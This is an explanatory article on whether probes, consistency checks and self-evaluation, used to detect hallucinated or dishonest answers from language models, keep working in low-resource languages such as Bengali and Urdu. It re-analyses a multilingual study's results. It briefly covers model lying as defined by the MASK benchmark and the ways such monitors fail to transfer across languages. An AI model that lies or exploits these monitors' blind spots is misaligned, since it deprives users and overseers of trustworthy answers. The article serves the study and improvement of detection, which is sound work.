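# Do hallucination and honesty detectors keep working across languages?

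## How the detectors work, and three ways they can fail in another language

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it learned from a very large collection of writing. Such models answer factual questions in dozens of languages, and their false answers are as fluent as their true ones. A detector is any procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be false or dishonest, so that a person or another program can check the answers with high scores. Researchers have built, tuned and tested most detectors in English, so experiments are needed to find out whether the scores still indicate which answers are likely to be false or dishonest when the question is in Bengali or Amharic. Nearly all the experiments so far used open models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect, with 1 to 70 billion parameters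 (the numbers adjusted during training).

### Hallucinations and lies

A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported, whether or not the model has the correct information stored. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, for the capital of Irion County, Texas. The model correctly answered Mertzon in English and German but named other places in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

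To show that a model's false answer is a lie, researchers need a second measurement showing that the model has the correct answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it. "Belief" here means the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt rewards deception. The researchers first put a proposition to the model in a prompt that creates a motive to say something false, then ask about the same proposition several times in neutral terms, and compare the answers. If the neutral answers contradict each other, they record no belief and count no lie. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a system assesses as true.

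A second language complicates the distinction between lying and hallucinating. The Llama model answers the question about Irion County correctly in English but names the wrong town in Hindi. By the test that Ren and colleagues use, the Hindi answer is a hallucination rather than a lie, because the model gives it in response to a neutral question, without any pressure, and so its statement matches its belief in that language. Anyone who wants to study lying in Hindi therefore has to establish the model's belief in Hindi first.

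### One question, three kinds of score

Suppose the model has just answered the English question "What is the capital of Irion County?" with "Mertzon".

A probe is a small classifier that scores that answer from the model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes for every piece of text it has read or written. Each piece of text has a long list of them at each layer, from 2,048 to 5,120 numbers in the models that *Grounding Probes* (2026) examined. To train a probe, researchers collect many answers that they know to be true or false, record the activations at one layer and one position (often the last piece of the answer), and fit a weight to each number. The probe scores a new answer by multiplying each activation by its weight, adding up the products, and squeezing the sum into the range from 0 to 1. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) writes this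 as σ(w·u), where u is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With made-up numbers, a weighted sum of −2 for "Mertzon" gives a score of 0.12, and a sum of +1 for a wrong town gives 0.73. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far along that direction an answer lies.

Such a probe can recover only what the activations already encode in this simple additive form, and its weights may fit some quirk of the training questions. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on a single English benchmark. Its accuracy was 82% on that benchmark but 54%, close to guessing, on other datasets in the same language. A probe's failure in Bengali may therefore have little to do with the language.

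A consistency-based detector puts the question about Irion County to the model several more times, with more randomness in the choice of words, and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. It does not use the activations. A model with a firm answer should keep giving Mertzon, while a model that is guessing should name different towns. One widely used version, SelfCheckGPT, measures how well the original answer agrees with the new samples. Another, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely the probability is spread over the groups. The numbers in the following example come from a capital-city question in *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023). Suppose three different towns have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy, −Σ p ln p, is 0.94. If the first two answers are instead "Mertzon" and "It's Mertzon", they merge into one meaning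 with probability 0.9, and the entropy drops to 0.33. The method needs no training and no labelled answers, but it misses the error when a model gives the same wrong town every time. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as catching a subset of hallucinations called confabulations, which are roughly the errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

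Self-evaluation uses the model's own confidence, which researchers can obtain in several ways. In the P(True) method, which *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) uses as a baseline, a new prompt presents the question with the answer "Mertzon" and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The probability that the model assigns to "True" is its confidence, and one minus that probability can serve as the detector's score. Another method needs less computation because it uses the probabilities with which the model wrote the original answer. If "Mertzon" consists of three pieces with probabilities 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95 (again constructed), their geometric mean is 0.80. These probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, since a model can split its probability between "Mertzon" and "The capital is Mertzon" without being uncertain about the town. Researchers can also ask the model to state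 its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure".

### Thresholds, AUROC and calibration

Someone has to choose a threshold, and the system flags any answer that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more false answers but also flags more true ones by mistake. A common procedure is to take a set of answers known to be true, usually in English, and choose the score that only 5% of them exceed.

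Most experiments avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one. Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The false answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a true answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank true answers as more suspect than false ones. Datta and colleagues chose AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold and holds up when the numbers of true and false answers are very unequal. Both properties help when comparing languages, since a model may answer mostly correctly in English and mostly wrongly in Urdu. However, AUROC does not show how a detector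 performs at any particular threshold.

Calibration is a different property: agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model says "80%" a hundred times, about eighty of those answers should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. In the form that Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, gives, each group's gap counts in proportion to its size:

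ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy of group − mean confidence of group|

Suppose a model gives sixty answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and forty at 60%, of which 26 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Good calibration does not imply good detection. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50% confidence has an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, subtracting 0.3 from every confidence in a well-calibrated set ruins the calibration without changing the ranking.

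### Training in one language, testing in another

Probes also differ in which languages their labelled examples come from. Datta and colleagues tried the three arrangements that recur in this literature. In-language training means training and testing the probe in the same language, such as Bengali. Zero-shot transfer means training it in one language, usually English, and testing it in another for which it has seen no labelled examples. Pooled training means training a single probe on labelled examples from several languages, normally including the one being tested.

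Zero-shot transfer takes less work and is probably the realistic option for most languages, because labeling data in Bengali, for example, requires someone who can tell true answers from false ones in that language, thousands of times. Consistency-based detectors and self-evaluation need no training, so they partly avoid this problem, but their users still have to set a threshold using data from some language.

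### What makes a language low-resource

The main concern is low-resource languages, meaning those with little text in the model's training data, such as Amharic or Sepedi. The term has no agreed definition. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that applied it to particular languages and found four kinds of criteria: social and political standing, human and digital resources, artifacts such as datasets and software, and how much say speakers have in what gets built. The most common criterion was a lack of data. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since Quechua has millions and still counts as low-resource.

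Developers seldom publish a model's training data, so researchers use proxies for how much of each language it contains. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It classifies languages above 1% as high-resource, those from 0.1% to 1% as medium and those below 0.1% as low, a group that includes Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Hindi is medium by this measure, but Datta and colleagues group it with the low-resource languages when they present the Irion County example. Two papers' results for "low-resource languages" may therefore cover different languages.

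Scarcity of text in a language also affects how a model's tokenizer cuts that language into tokens, the small pieces mentioned above. The standard way to build a tokenizer, described in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026), starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. In English text, "s" and "h" soon merge into "sh", and frequent words end up as single tokens. Because English dominates the text, it fills most of the vocabulary, and a word in Amharic script remains a string of fragments. Câmara counted tokens for the same 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that Amharic needed 6.8 times as many as English even with the newest commercial tokenizer in the comparison, from 2024. The ratio depends heavily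 on the tokenizer. Among those in use in 2026, *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) reports between 1.3 and 4.6 times the English count for Hindi and between 2.4 and 14.3 times for Khmer.

This can distort a detector's score directly. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with each added token. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer gets 0.73 and an eighteen-token answer gets 0.15. A correct answer in a language whose words are split into many tokens would therefore look far more doubtful than the same answer in English. Averaging per token fixes this example, but it assumes that word fragments are as predictable as whole words, and they may not be.

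### Three ways to fail

**The signal is absent.** In some languages, the model's activations may not differ between true and false answers, in which case no choice of probe weights will separate them. Similarly, a consistency-based detector fails if the model's samples agree just as often when it is wrong as when it is right, and self-evaluation fails if the model's confidence is the same in both cases. Training on data from the language does not help, so an AUROC that stays near 0.5 after a probe is trained on plenty of good labelled examples from that language suggests this failure. It does not prove it, because the information might be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

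**The signal points in another direction.** The activations still separate true claims from false ones, but along a direction the English probe does not measure. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models judge claims in eight languages, gives a toy example in which each activation is three numbers. In English, two true claims sit at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) and two false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), so a read-out of the first number alone sorts them perfectly. In Arabic, the true claims sit at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0) and the false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0). The first number is now 4 or 6 whether the claim is true or false, so the English read-out does no better than chance. The second number, which that read-out ignores, separates the Arabic claims perfectly. The paper's read-out is the model's own verdict, but the geometry is the same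 for a probe trained in English.

Probes can have a similar problem when the task changes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes on general knowledge, biology, arithmetic and other question sets. They compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and the less alike two directions were, the worse each probe tended to do on the other's questions. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so "orthogonal" slightly overstates the result. The study still shows that a probe can fail on a new set of questions where another probe, trained on that set, succeeds. If the same happens between languages, zero-shot transfer should fail while in-language training works. Detectors without a trained direction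 cannot fail in quite this way, though their ranking could in principle reverse.

**The signal is intact but its scores are shifted.** The detector ranks answers as well as before, but the threshold is in the wrong place. As a constructed example, suppose that in English the scores of true answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of false answers follow N(2.49,1). A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the true answers and 80% of the false ones, and the AUROC is about 0.96. Now suppose that in another language every score is lower by 1.

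| Constructed case | Threshold | True answers flagged | False answers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.645 | 5% | 80% | 0.96 |
| All scores lower by 1 | 1.645 | 0.4% | 44% | 0.96 |
| All scores lower by 1, threshold set again | 0.645 | 5% | 80% | 0.96 |
| All scores higher by 1 | 1.645 | 26% | 97% | 0.96 |

With the English threshold, the share of false answers caught falls from 80% to about 44%. The AUROC within each language stays the same, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change their order. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both languages would hardly reveal the problem either, since the combined AUROC is still 0.94. An upward shift, which fragmented text might produce, causes many false alarms instead. Aziz and colleagues observed downward shifts in low-resource languages in real models, but their probes were for harmful requests rather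 than false answers.

A shift is easier to fix than the other two failures, because the probe can stay as it is and only the threshold has to be reset, using some labelled answers in the new language. A signal that points in a different direction calls for new training data or some correction of the activations, and if the signal is absent, the detector cannot work. Telling these failures apart requires at least an in-language AUROC, a zero-shot AUROC and the share of false answers caught at the English threshold. The failures can also occur together. Ahmad and colleagues divided up the average gap between English and other languages in eight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They attributed slightly more than half of it to truth that the activations encoded less well, and the rest to truth that the activations encoded but the model's verdict did not reflect.

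## Four models in five languages: probes and repeated sampling compared

In a paper for the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, Datta and colleagues compared probes, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy on the same answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They trained probes in each language, in English only, and on all the languages together, which can help show whether a signal is absent from a language or only points in a different direction. They concluded that the detectors lose much less performance across languages than the models do. In Bengali, for example, a model's accuracy may collapse while a probe's AUROC falls only a little. Their data support this conclusion for short factual questions, but much less for multiple-choice questions. The probes also need labelled answers in each language.

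### Models, questions and labels

The experiment used four open models: two Mistral models, with 7 and 24 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. The factual questions come from T-REx, a collection of more than 11 million facts extracted from Wikipedia. Datta and colleagues kept questions about the capital of a place (2,500 questions), the country where something is located (2,500) and the official language of a place (2,374). They dropped other kinds of fact that would have made poor tests, such as continents, because the answer to more than half of those questions was Antarctica.

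OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translated the questions and reference answers into the other four languages, and the researchers called the result mTREx. Most translation problems involved names. For example, some of the systems they tried translated the company name Future Shop literally into Hindi, as "shop of the future". The researchers checked 600 of the final translations by hand and found about 90% correct.

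They also used multiple-choice science and humanities questions from Global-MMLU, which covers all of their languages except Urdu. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) uses professional translations for German and Bengali, and machine translations corrected by paid annotators for Hindi. These translations are probably more reliable than those in mTREx, but the questions still come from American exams. In a sample that Singh's team annotated, 68% of the humanities questions required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge, mostly about the West, compared with about 3% of the science questions. Singh and colleagues class Hindi as high-resource and Bengali as mid-resource, so results for these two languages may not carry over to a lower-resource language like Amharic.

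Each answer must be labelled true or false before it can be used to train or test a detector. For mTREx, Datta and colleagues counted an answer as true if it contained the reference answer, ignoring capitalization. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, had checked the same rule on 100 English trivia answers and found it right in 98. In the multilingual study, people checked 750 answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama and found the rule right for over 95% of the English answers and over 88% of those in other languages.

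These averages hide a weakness in the Capitals questions, where the rule was right in 90% of English cases but only 80 to 82% in the other languages. Most of the mistakes outside English were true answers that the rule marked as false because the model had spelled a name differently from the reference. In Bengali, for instance, the model correctly gave Kingstown as the capital of a parish in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but wrote one letter combination differently. In English, the rule more typically marked false answers as true. Asked for the capital of Houghton County, the model named the wrong town, but the rule accepted its answer because it also contained the reference answer, "Houghton".

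Together, these mistakes exaggerate the fall in accuracy. Under the rule, the larger Llama answered 86% of the Capitals questions correctly in English and 37% in Bengali. If every mistake had gone in the typical direction, the real figures would be about 76% and 55%, and the gap would be 21 points instead of 49. That is an extreme case based on samples of only 50 answers per language, but spelling could account for a large part of the gap.

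The effect of the wrong labels on the detectors' scores is harder to estimate. If a probe cannot predict which names the model will spell unusually, the mislabelled answers pull its AUROC toward 0.5, the level of guessing. In that case, correct labels would raise the AUROC of the larger Llama's Bengali probe from 0.69 to about 0.77. But a probe might also learn to predict the odd spellings, and then its AUROC would partly measure how well it does so. Global-MMLU avoids the problem because its labelling rule only compares one letter with another.

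### What each detector had to work with

The probes read the model's last layer at the first token of the answer, so they score an answer before the model has written most of it. Datta and colleagues built one version on the output of self-attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, and another on the fully connected activations, which come from the part that processes each token separately. Each probe is a small neural network with 256 hidden units, slightly more flexible than a weighted sum. For every model, task and language, the researchers trained a probe on 80% of the labelled answers (about 2,000) and tested it on the remaining 20% (about 500).

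For the consistency-based detectors, the model produced 20 additional answers to each question. The researchers used the simplest form of SelfCheckGPT, which counts words or word sequences in the samples and uses those counts to measure how improbable the original answer is. For semantic entropy, they used LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from many languages as lists of numbers, and grouped two answers together if their similarity exceeded 0.75.

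A higher SelfCheckGPT score means less consistency, as in the original definition in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), but the paper mistakenly describes it as a sign of more. The paper gives the score as 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the average negative log-probability of the original answer. The score therefore rises as the answer becomes less probable, from 0.10 when x is 0.1 to 0.86 when x is 2. Most of the resulting AUROC values are well above guessing, so the calculations probably used the right direction.

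The table averages results over the four models for one factual task and one multiple-choice task. Its probes use the fully connected activations and were trained and tested in the same language. From here on, AUROC values are multiplied by 100, as in the paper, so random guessing scores 50.

| Task and measure | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals: model's accuracy (%) | 77 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
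| Capitals: probe AUROC | 79 | 75 | 71 | 74 | 70 |
| Capitals: SelfCheckGPT AUROC | 74 | 70 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
| Capitals: semantic entropy AUROC | 71 | 64 | 59 | 61 | 59 |
| Humanities: model's accuracy (%) | 66 | 56 | 46 | 42 | – |
| Humanities: probe AUROC | 79 | 75 | 66 | 62 | – |
| Humanities: SelfCheckGPT AUROC | 58 | 60 | 54 | 53 | – |
| Humanities: semantic entropy AUROC | 61 | 62 | 57 | 56 | – |

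On Capitals, the models lose 64% of their English accuracy in Bengali, while the probe's AUROC falls from 79 to 74. The AUROC falls less on the other factual tasks, from 84 to 82 on Country and from 83 to 82 on Official Language, although the models' accuracy drops by about 50 points on both. The probe's AUROC falls more on the multiple-choice tasks, from 79 to 62 on Humanities and from 80 to 66 on science questions.

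### Measuring robustness

To support their claim of robustness, Datta and colleagues introduced a measure called TPHR, the Task Performance to Hallucination Ratio. For a language L it is

TPHR(L) = log₁₀ ( |accuracy in English − accuracy in L| ÷ |AUROC in English − AUROC in L| )

A TPHR of 0 means accuracy and AUROC changed by the same number of points, and a TPHR of 1 means accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC. For Capitals in Bengali, the average accuracy falls by 49 points and the probe's AUROC by 5, so the ratio is 9.8 and the TPHR is 0.99. The paper treats high values like this as evidence that detectors are stable.

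The ratio is flawed because accuracy and AUROC have different floors. A model that can't answer questions about capitals has an accuracy near 0%, but a detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50. A probe with an AUROC of 79 can lose only 29 points before it is useless, while a model with an accuracy of 77% can lose 77, so a ten-point drop matters much more for the probe. On the multiple-choice tasks, the accuracy floor rises to 25% because the model can guess among four options.

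Dividing each loss by the distance between the English score and the floor gives a fairer comparison. On Capitals in Urdu, the probe's drop from 79 to 70 is a loss of 9 of the 29 points above the floor, or 31% of its signal. Dividing by 79 would give only 11%. The next table applies this calculation to Bengali. It uses the paper's rounded averages, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

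| Loss from English to Bengali, as a share of the score above its floor | Model's accuracy | Probe | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 64% | 17% | 33% | 48% |
| Country | 64% | 6% | 46% | 26% |
| Official Language | 62% | 3% | slight gain | 11% |
| Science | 53% | 47% | 56% | 50% |
| Humanities | 59% | 59% | 63% | 45% |

The claim that probes are robust across languages holds on the factual questions, where they lose a much smaller share of their signal than the models lose of their accuracy. It does not hold on the multiple-choice questions, where the probes lose about half of their signal and the models lose roughly the same share of their accuracy. Semantic entropy also does worse than its raw scores suggest. On Capitals in Hindi, it loses 57% of its signal while the models lose 58% of their accuracy.

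AUROC is not a perfectly even scale, so these shares are rough too. But the results are similar if we convert each AUROC to the distance between two bell curves that would produce it. The probe then loses about 20% of that distance on Capitals in Bengali and 62% on Humanities.

TPHR also becomes unstable when the AUROC hardly changes, because it divides by a number close to zero. One of the highest values in the paper comes from the smaller Mistral on Country questions in Urdu. From English to Urdu, accuracy falls from 73% to 5% and the probe's AUROC from 79 to 77, so the ratio is 34. When the researchers repeated the training with 20 random splits of the data, the AUROC averaged 79.3 in English and 74.6 in Urdu, which reduces the ratio to about 14. A change of this kind is not surprising, since at 5% accuracy a test set of 500 answers contains only about 25 true ones.

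Finally, the formula ignores the direction of each change. With the larger Mistral, the probe for Official Language improves from 82 in English to 89 in German, while the model's accuracy falls by 13 points. The ratio is 1.9, the same as if the probe had become 7 points worse.

### Why the multiple-choice scores fall so far

The smaller Mistral has the most dramatic result on Humanities, where its probe falls from 73 in English to 51 in Bengali and loses nearly all of its signal. However, the model's own accuracy in Bengali is 26%, hardly better than picking at random. Most of its correct answers must therefore be lucky guesses, which a detector that reads the model's internals cannot distinguish from unlucky ones.

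Lucky guesses limit how well a detector can score. If the model reliably answers some questions correctly and picks one of the four options at random for the rest, an accuracy of 26% means it reliably answers only about 1% of the questions. Even a detector that identified every guess would then have an AUROC of about 53, because it could not rank the lucky guesses above the unlucky ones. The probe's 51 is close to that limit, so it is weak evidence that the probe itself fails in Bengali.

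Lucky guesses do not explain the result for the larger Llama, which answers 63% of the Humanities questions correctly in Bengali. On the same assumption, about 51% of its answers are correct from knowledge and another 12% are correct guesses. A perfect detector of guessing would have an AUROC of (51 + 12 × 0.5) ÷ 63, or about 90, but the probe reaches only 72, down from 86 in English. The probe loses 39% of its signal, while the model loses 31% of its accuracy above the floor. The detector therefore degrades more than the model, although the ratio behind TPHR, 1.2, suggests the opposite.

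This probe was trained on Bengali answers, so the cause cannot be a wrong direction carried over from English. The last layer may contain less information about truth in Bengali, or 2,000 examples may be too few to find it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it did not vary the number of examples or the layer.

### What the probes may have learned

Datta and colleagues suggest that detection holds up across languages because it is easier than answering. A model has to choose each token from a large vocabulary, whereas a detector only chooses between true and false. As evidence, they compare the entropy of the model and the probe, which measures how widely each spreads its probabilities. On Capitals, the entropy of the larger Mistral's first token rises from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu. The figures they cite for the probe are from the Country questions instead,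 where its entropy barely changes, from 0.30 to 0.34.

On Capitals, though, the entropy of the same kind of probe more than doubles, from 0.21 to 0.46. A choice between two options has a maximum entropy of 0.69, while a choice among thousands of tokens can have a far higher one, so the two quantities were unlikely to change by similar amounts. In any case, low entropy shows only that a probe is confident, not that it is correct.

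Another possibility is that the probes learned which questions are hard. They read the activations at the start of the answer, after the model has processed the whole question, so they may pick up what the question is about. If a model usually gets the capitals of countries right but not those of American counties, a probe could do well just by recognizing questions about counties. Trained separately in each language, such a probe would work about as well in Bengali as in English without detecting any uncertainty in the model. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes shortcuts of this kind in datasets for predicting hallucinations.

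A probe that relies on a shortcut may still be useful as long as the questions stay the same, but it can fail when they change. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a spurious correlation in the data largely explained the best results on the hallucination-detection benchmark RAGTruth. All the methods analysed performed close to guessing on a different kind of data. The multilingual study trained a separate probe for each task, so its in-language scores do not show whether a Bengali probe for capitals would work on other Bengali questions. To rule out shortcuts, one could train a classifier on the text of the questions alone and see whether the probe beats it in every language.

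### Good detection with a poor model

Even a detector that kept its AUROC in Bengali would protect Bengali users less well, because the model gives them many more false answers. The averages for Capitals allow a rough estimate of how many false answers a detector would catch, assuming that its scores follow bell curves of equal width. With the threshold set separately in each language to flag 20% of the true answers, it would catch about 62% of the false answers in English and 53% in Bengali.

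Of every 100 English answers, 77 are true and 23 false, and the detector leaves about 62 true answers and 9 false ones unflagged. Of every 100 Bengali answers, only 28 are true, and the detector leaves about 22 true answers and 34 false ones unflagged. An unflagged answer therefore has about a 1 in 8 chance of being false in English and a 6 in 10 chance in Bengali. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions about the curves and are affected by the labelling mistakes described above, but the gap is much too large to come from the detector alone.

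### Probes against repeated sampling

Probes trained and tested in the same language have a higher average AUROC than either consistency-based detector in every language and on every task. On Country questions, for example, the probe scores 76 in Hindi, 82 in Bengali and 79 in Urdu. SelfCheckGPT scores 63, 64 and 68, and semantic entropy scores 70 in all three. There are exceptions for individual models. With the larger Mistral, SelfCheckGPT scores 78 on Capitals in English, while the probe scores 76.

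The performance of the consistency-based detectors also varies a lot by task. On Official Language, semantic entropy averages 68 in English, 66 in Bengali and 69 in Urdu, but on Capitals it falls from 71 in English to 59 in Urdu. On the multiple-choice questions, both methods are weak even in English, where they average between 58 and 62, and they score only slightly lower in Hindi and Bengali, at 53 to 57.

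SelfCheckGPT's scores deserve some caution. Datta and colleagues repeated the test with 10, 15 and 20 samples and wrote that the results hardly changed. Their figures support this for semantic entropy, and for SelfCheckGPT with the smaller Llama on the factual tasks. But with the larger Mistral on Capitals in English, SelfCheckGPT scores 78 with 20 samples and averages 59 over the three settings, so the other two settings must average about 50, which is no better than guessing. Five more samples should not improve a detector that much, so there may be an error in some of these runs. SelfCheckGPT also stayed close to 50 in earlier English experiments by Snyder and colleagues, which used older models and sampled with much less randomness, while most probes scored between 70 and 80.

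The comparison also favours the probes because they had about 2,000 labelled answers in each language, while the other detectors had none. For a team with labels only in English, the relevant comparison is with a probe trained in English and applied to the other languages without further training (zero-shot transfer). On Capitals and Country, the self-attention probe trained in English scores below both consistency-based detectors in all four other languages. It still outperforms them on the multiple-choice tasks, scoring 60 on Humanities in Bengali against 53 for SelfCheckGPT and 56 for semantic entropy. So without local labels, repeated sampling looks like the better choice for short factual answers, though it requires generating 20 additional answers per question.

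### What happens when the labels are only in English

The next table shows the self-attention probe's average AUROC on Capitals under the three training arrangements. The same probe scores 80 when trained and tested in English.

| Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as the test | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| English only | 62 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| All five languages | 72 | 68 | 71 | 67 |

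Training only in English removes most of the signal. In Urdu, the probe's score drops from 20 points above guessing to 2. German keeps about half of its signal, perhaps because it is closer to English and uses the same script. But on Country questions German does no better than Bengali, with a zero-shot score of 62 for both. For three of the models, the researchers also averaged the activations over up to ten tokens of the answer. The zero-shot scores on Capitals still lay between 58 and 67, so reading only the first token is not the main problem.

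On the multiple-choice questions, by contrast, a probe trained on English does nearly as well as one trained on the target language. For Humanities, the self-attention probe scores 76 in English. In Bengali it scores 62 with Bengali training and 60 with English training, so 14 of the 16 points are lost even with Bengali labels. For Capitals in Bengali, the score falls by 9 points with Bengali training and by another 15 with English training. The main problem thus seems to be a weaker signal on Humanities and a signal in a different direction on Capitals.

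One possible reason is that multiple-choice answers begin with A, B, C or D in every language, while answers to factual questions begin with a Latin, Devanagari, Bengali or Arabic letter, depending on the language. The last layer determines the next token, so its activations may differ more between languages when the tokens do. The poor transfer to German on Country questions suggests that script is at most part of the explanation.

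To explain why zero-shot transfer fails, Datta and colleagues give an example in which each answer is represented by a single number. In English, false answers are normally distributed around −5 and true ones around 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. In Urdu, false answers lie around 10 and true ones around −10. A probe can separate the two groups almost perfectly in either language, but one trained in English gets nearly every Urdu answer wrong.

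The example reverses true and false rather than moving the threshold. If the Urdu scores had only shifted, with false answers around 5 and true ones around 15, the AUROC would still be nearly 100. The zero-shot AUROC within each language did fall, so a uniform shift in the scores cannot be the whole explanation, though one may also have occurred.

The results do not fit a full reversal either, because that would give an AUROC near 0, well below guessing. The averages for Capitals lie between 52 and 62, and the lowest zero-shot score for any single model and task is 41. A reversal would also be easy to fix by inverting the English probe's scores, which would require only enough Urdu labels to detect the problem.

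Nearly perpendicular directions explain the pattern better. In the toy example from Ahmad and colleagues, the first number separates true from false claims in English and the second does so in Arabic, so an English probe has an AUROC near 50 in Arabic. A probe that adds the two numbers ranks the claims correctly within both languages, and pooled training would need to find a direction like that. If the directions overlapped somewhat, the zero-shot scores would be slightly above 50, as most of them are.

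### Pooled training as a repair

Pooled training recovers nearly all of the loss on Capitals, with 72 in German, 68 in Hindi, 71 in Bengali and 67 in Urdu, so one probe can serve all five languages. But the pooled training set includes as many labelled answers in each language as that language's own set, plus those from the other four. The additional answers don't improve on in-language training, so there is no sign that English labels can replace Bengali ones. On Humanities in Bengali, where the signal is weak, pooled training leaves the self-attention probe at 62.

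Fewer labels in each language may be enough. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model will succeed before it answers. The pooled version was trained on 2,100 prompts, 210 from each of ten languages. It recovered a substantial part of what the English version lost, using the same total number of prompts. However, there was less to recover, since the English probe averaged 72.9 over nine languages and the in-language probes averaged 75.8. The task and the layer were also different, so the result does not show that 210 labels per language would repair a probe for capitals.

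Training a probe on more languages does not always help. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained a probe for harmful requests on ten languages, with 6,000 examples in each, to see whether English-only training explained its poor result on one of the tests. AUROC rose by 3.3 points for Mistral but fell for the other three model families, and the average across all four fell by 0.6 points.

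## Comparing repeated answers when meaning is harder to judge

Repeated sampling needs no labelled answers, which makes it attractive for a language like Bengali. But it relies on a tool to check whether two answers mean the same thing, and that tool may work poorly in Bengali. On the Capitals questions, semantic entropy's AUROC falls from 71 in English to 59 in Urdu. The Urdu samples may contain less information about which answers are false, or the tool may have grouped them badly.

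### How a detector decides that two answers agree

Kuhn and colleagues group answers with an entailment model, a classifier that labels whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The detector attaches the question to each answer, because a single word such as "Paris" implies nothing by itself. Two answers belong to the same group if, according to the classifier, each implies the other. The detector compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

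When the researchers checked the classifier against 300 hand-labelled answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a passage. Both sets of questions are in English, as is MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used to train the classifier to recognise entailment, so these figures don't show how accurate it would be in Urdu. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (November 2026) still uses an English classifier of this type, and in some runs it cuts each pair of answers to 100 tokens. That is plenty for short English answers, but in a script that needs several times as many tokens, the same limit could remove the words in which two answers differ.

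The alternative is to compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences. Datta and colleagues obtained theirs from LaBSE. Their similarity cut-off of 0.75 adds a second threshold to the detector, and a score of 0.75 may not indicate the same closeness in meaning in Urdu as in English.

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal et al., 2026) tries to choose the groups more carefully by rejecting any grouping in which a group is too spread out. It sets the permitted spread separately for each model and dataset, using the value that gives the best AUROC on labelled answers, so this detector needs labels. The procedure puts all the answers into one group only if their embeddings are practically identical. Otherwise it looks for at least two groups, so a model that spells one name in two ways will always seem somewhat uncertain.

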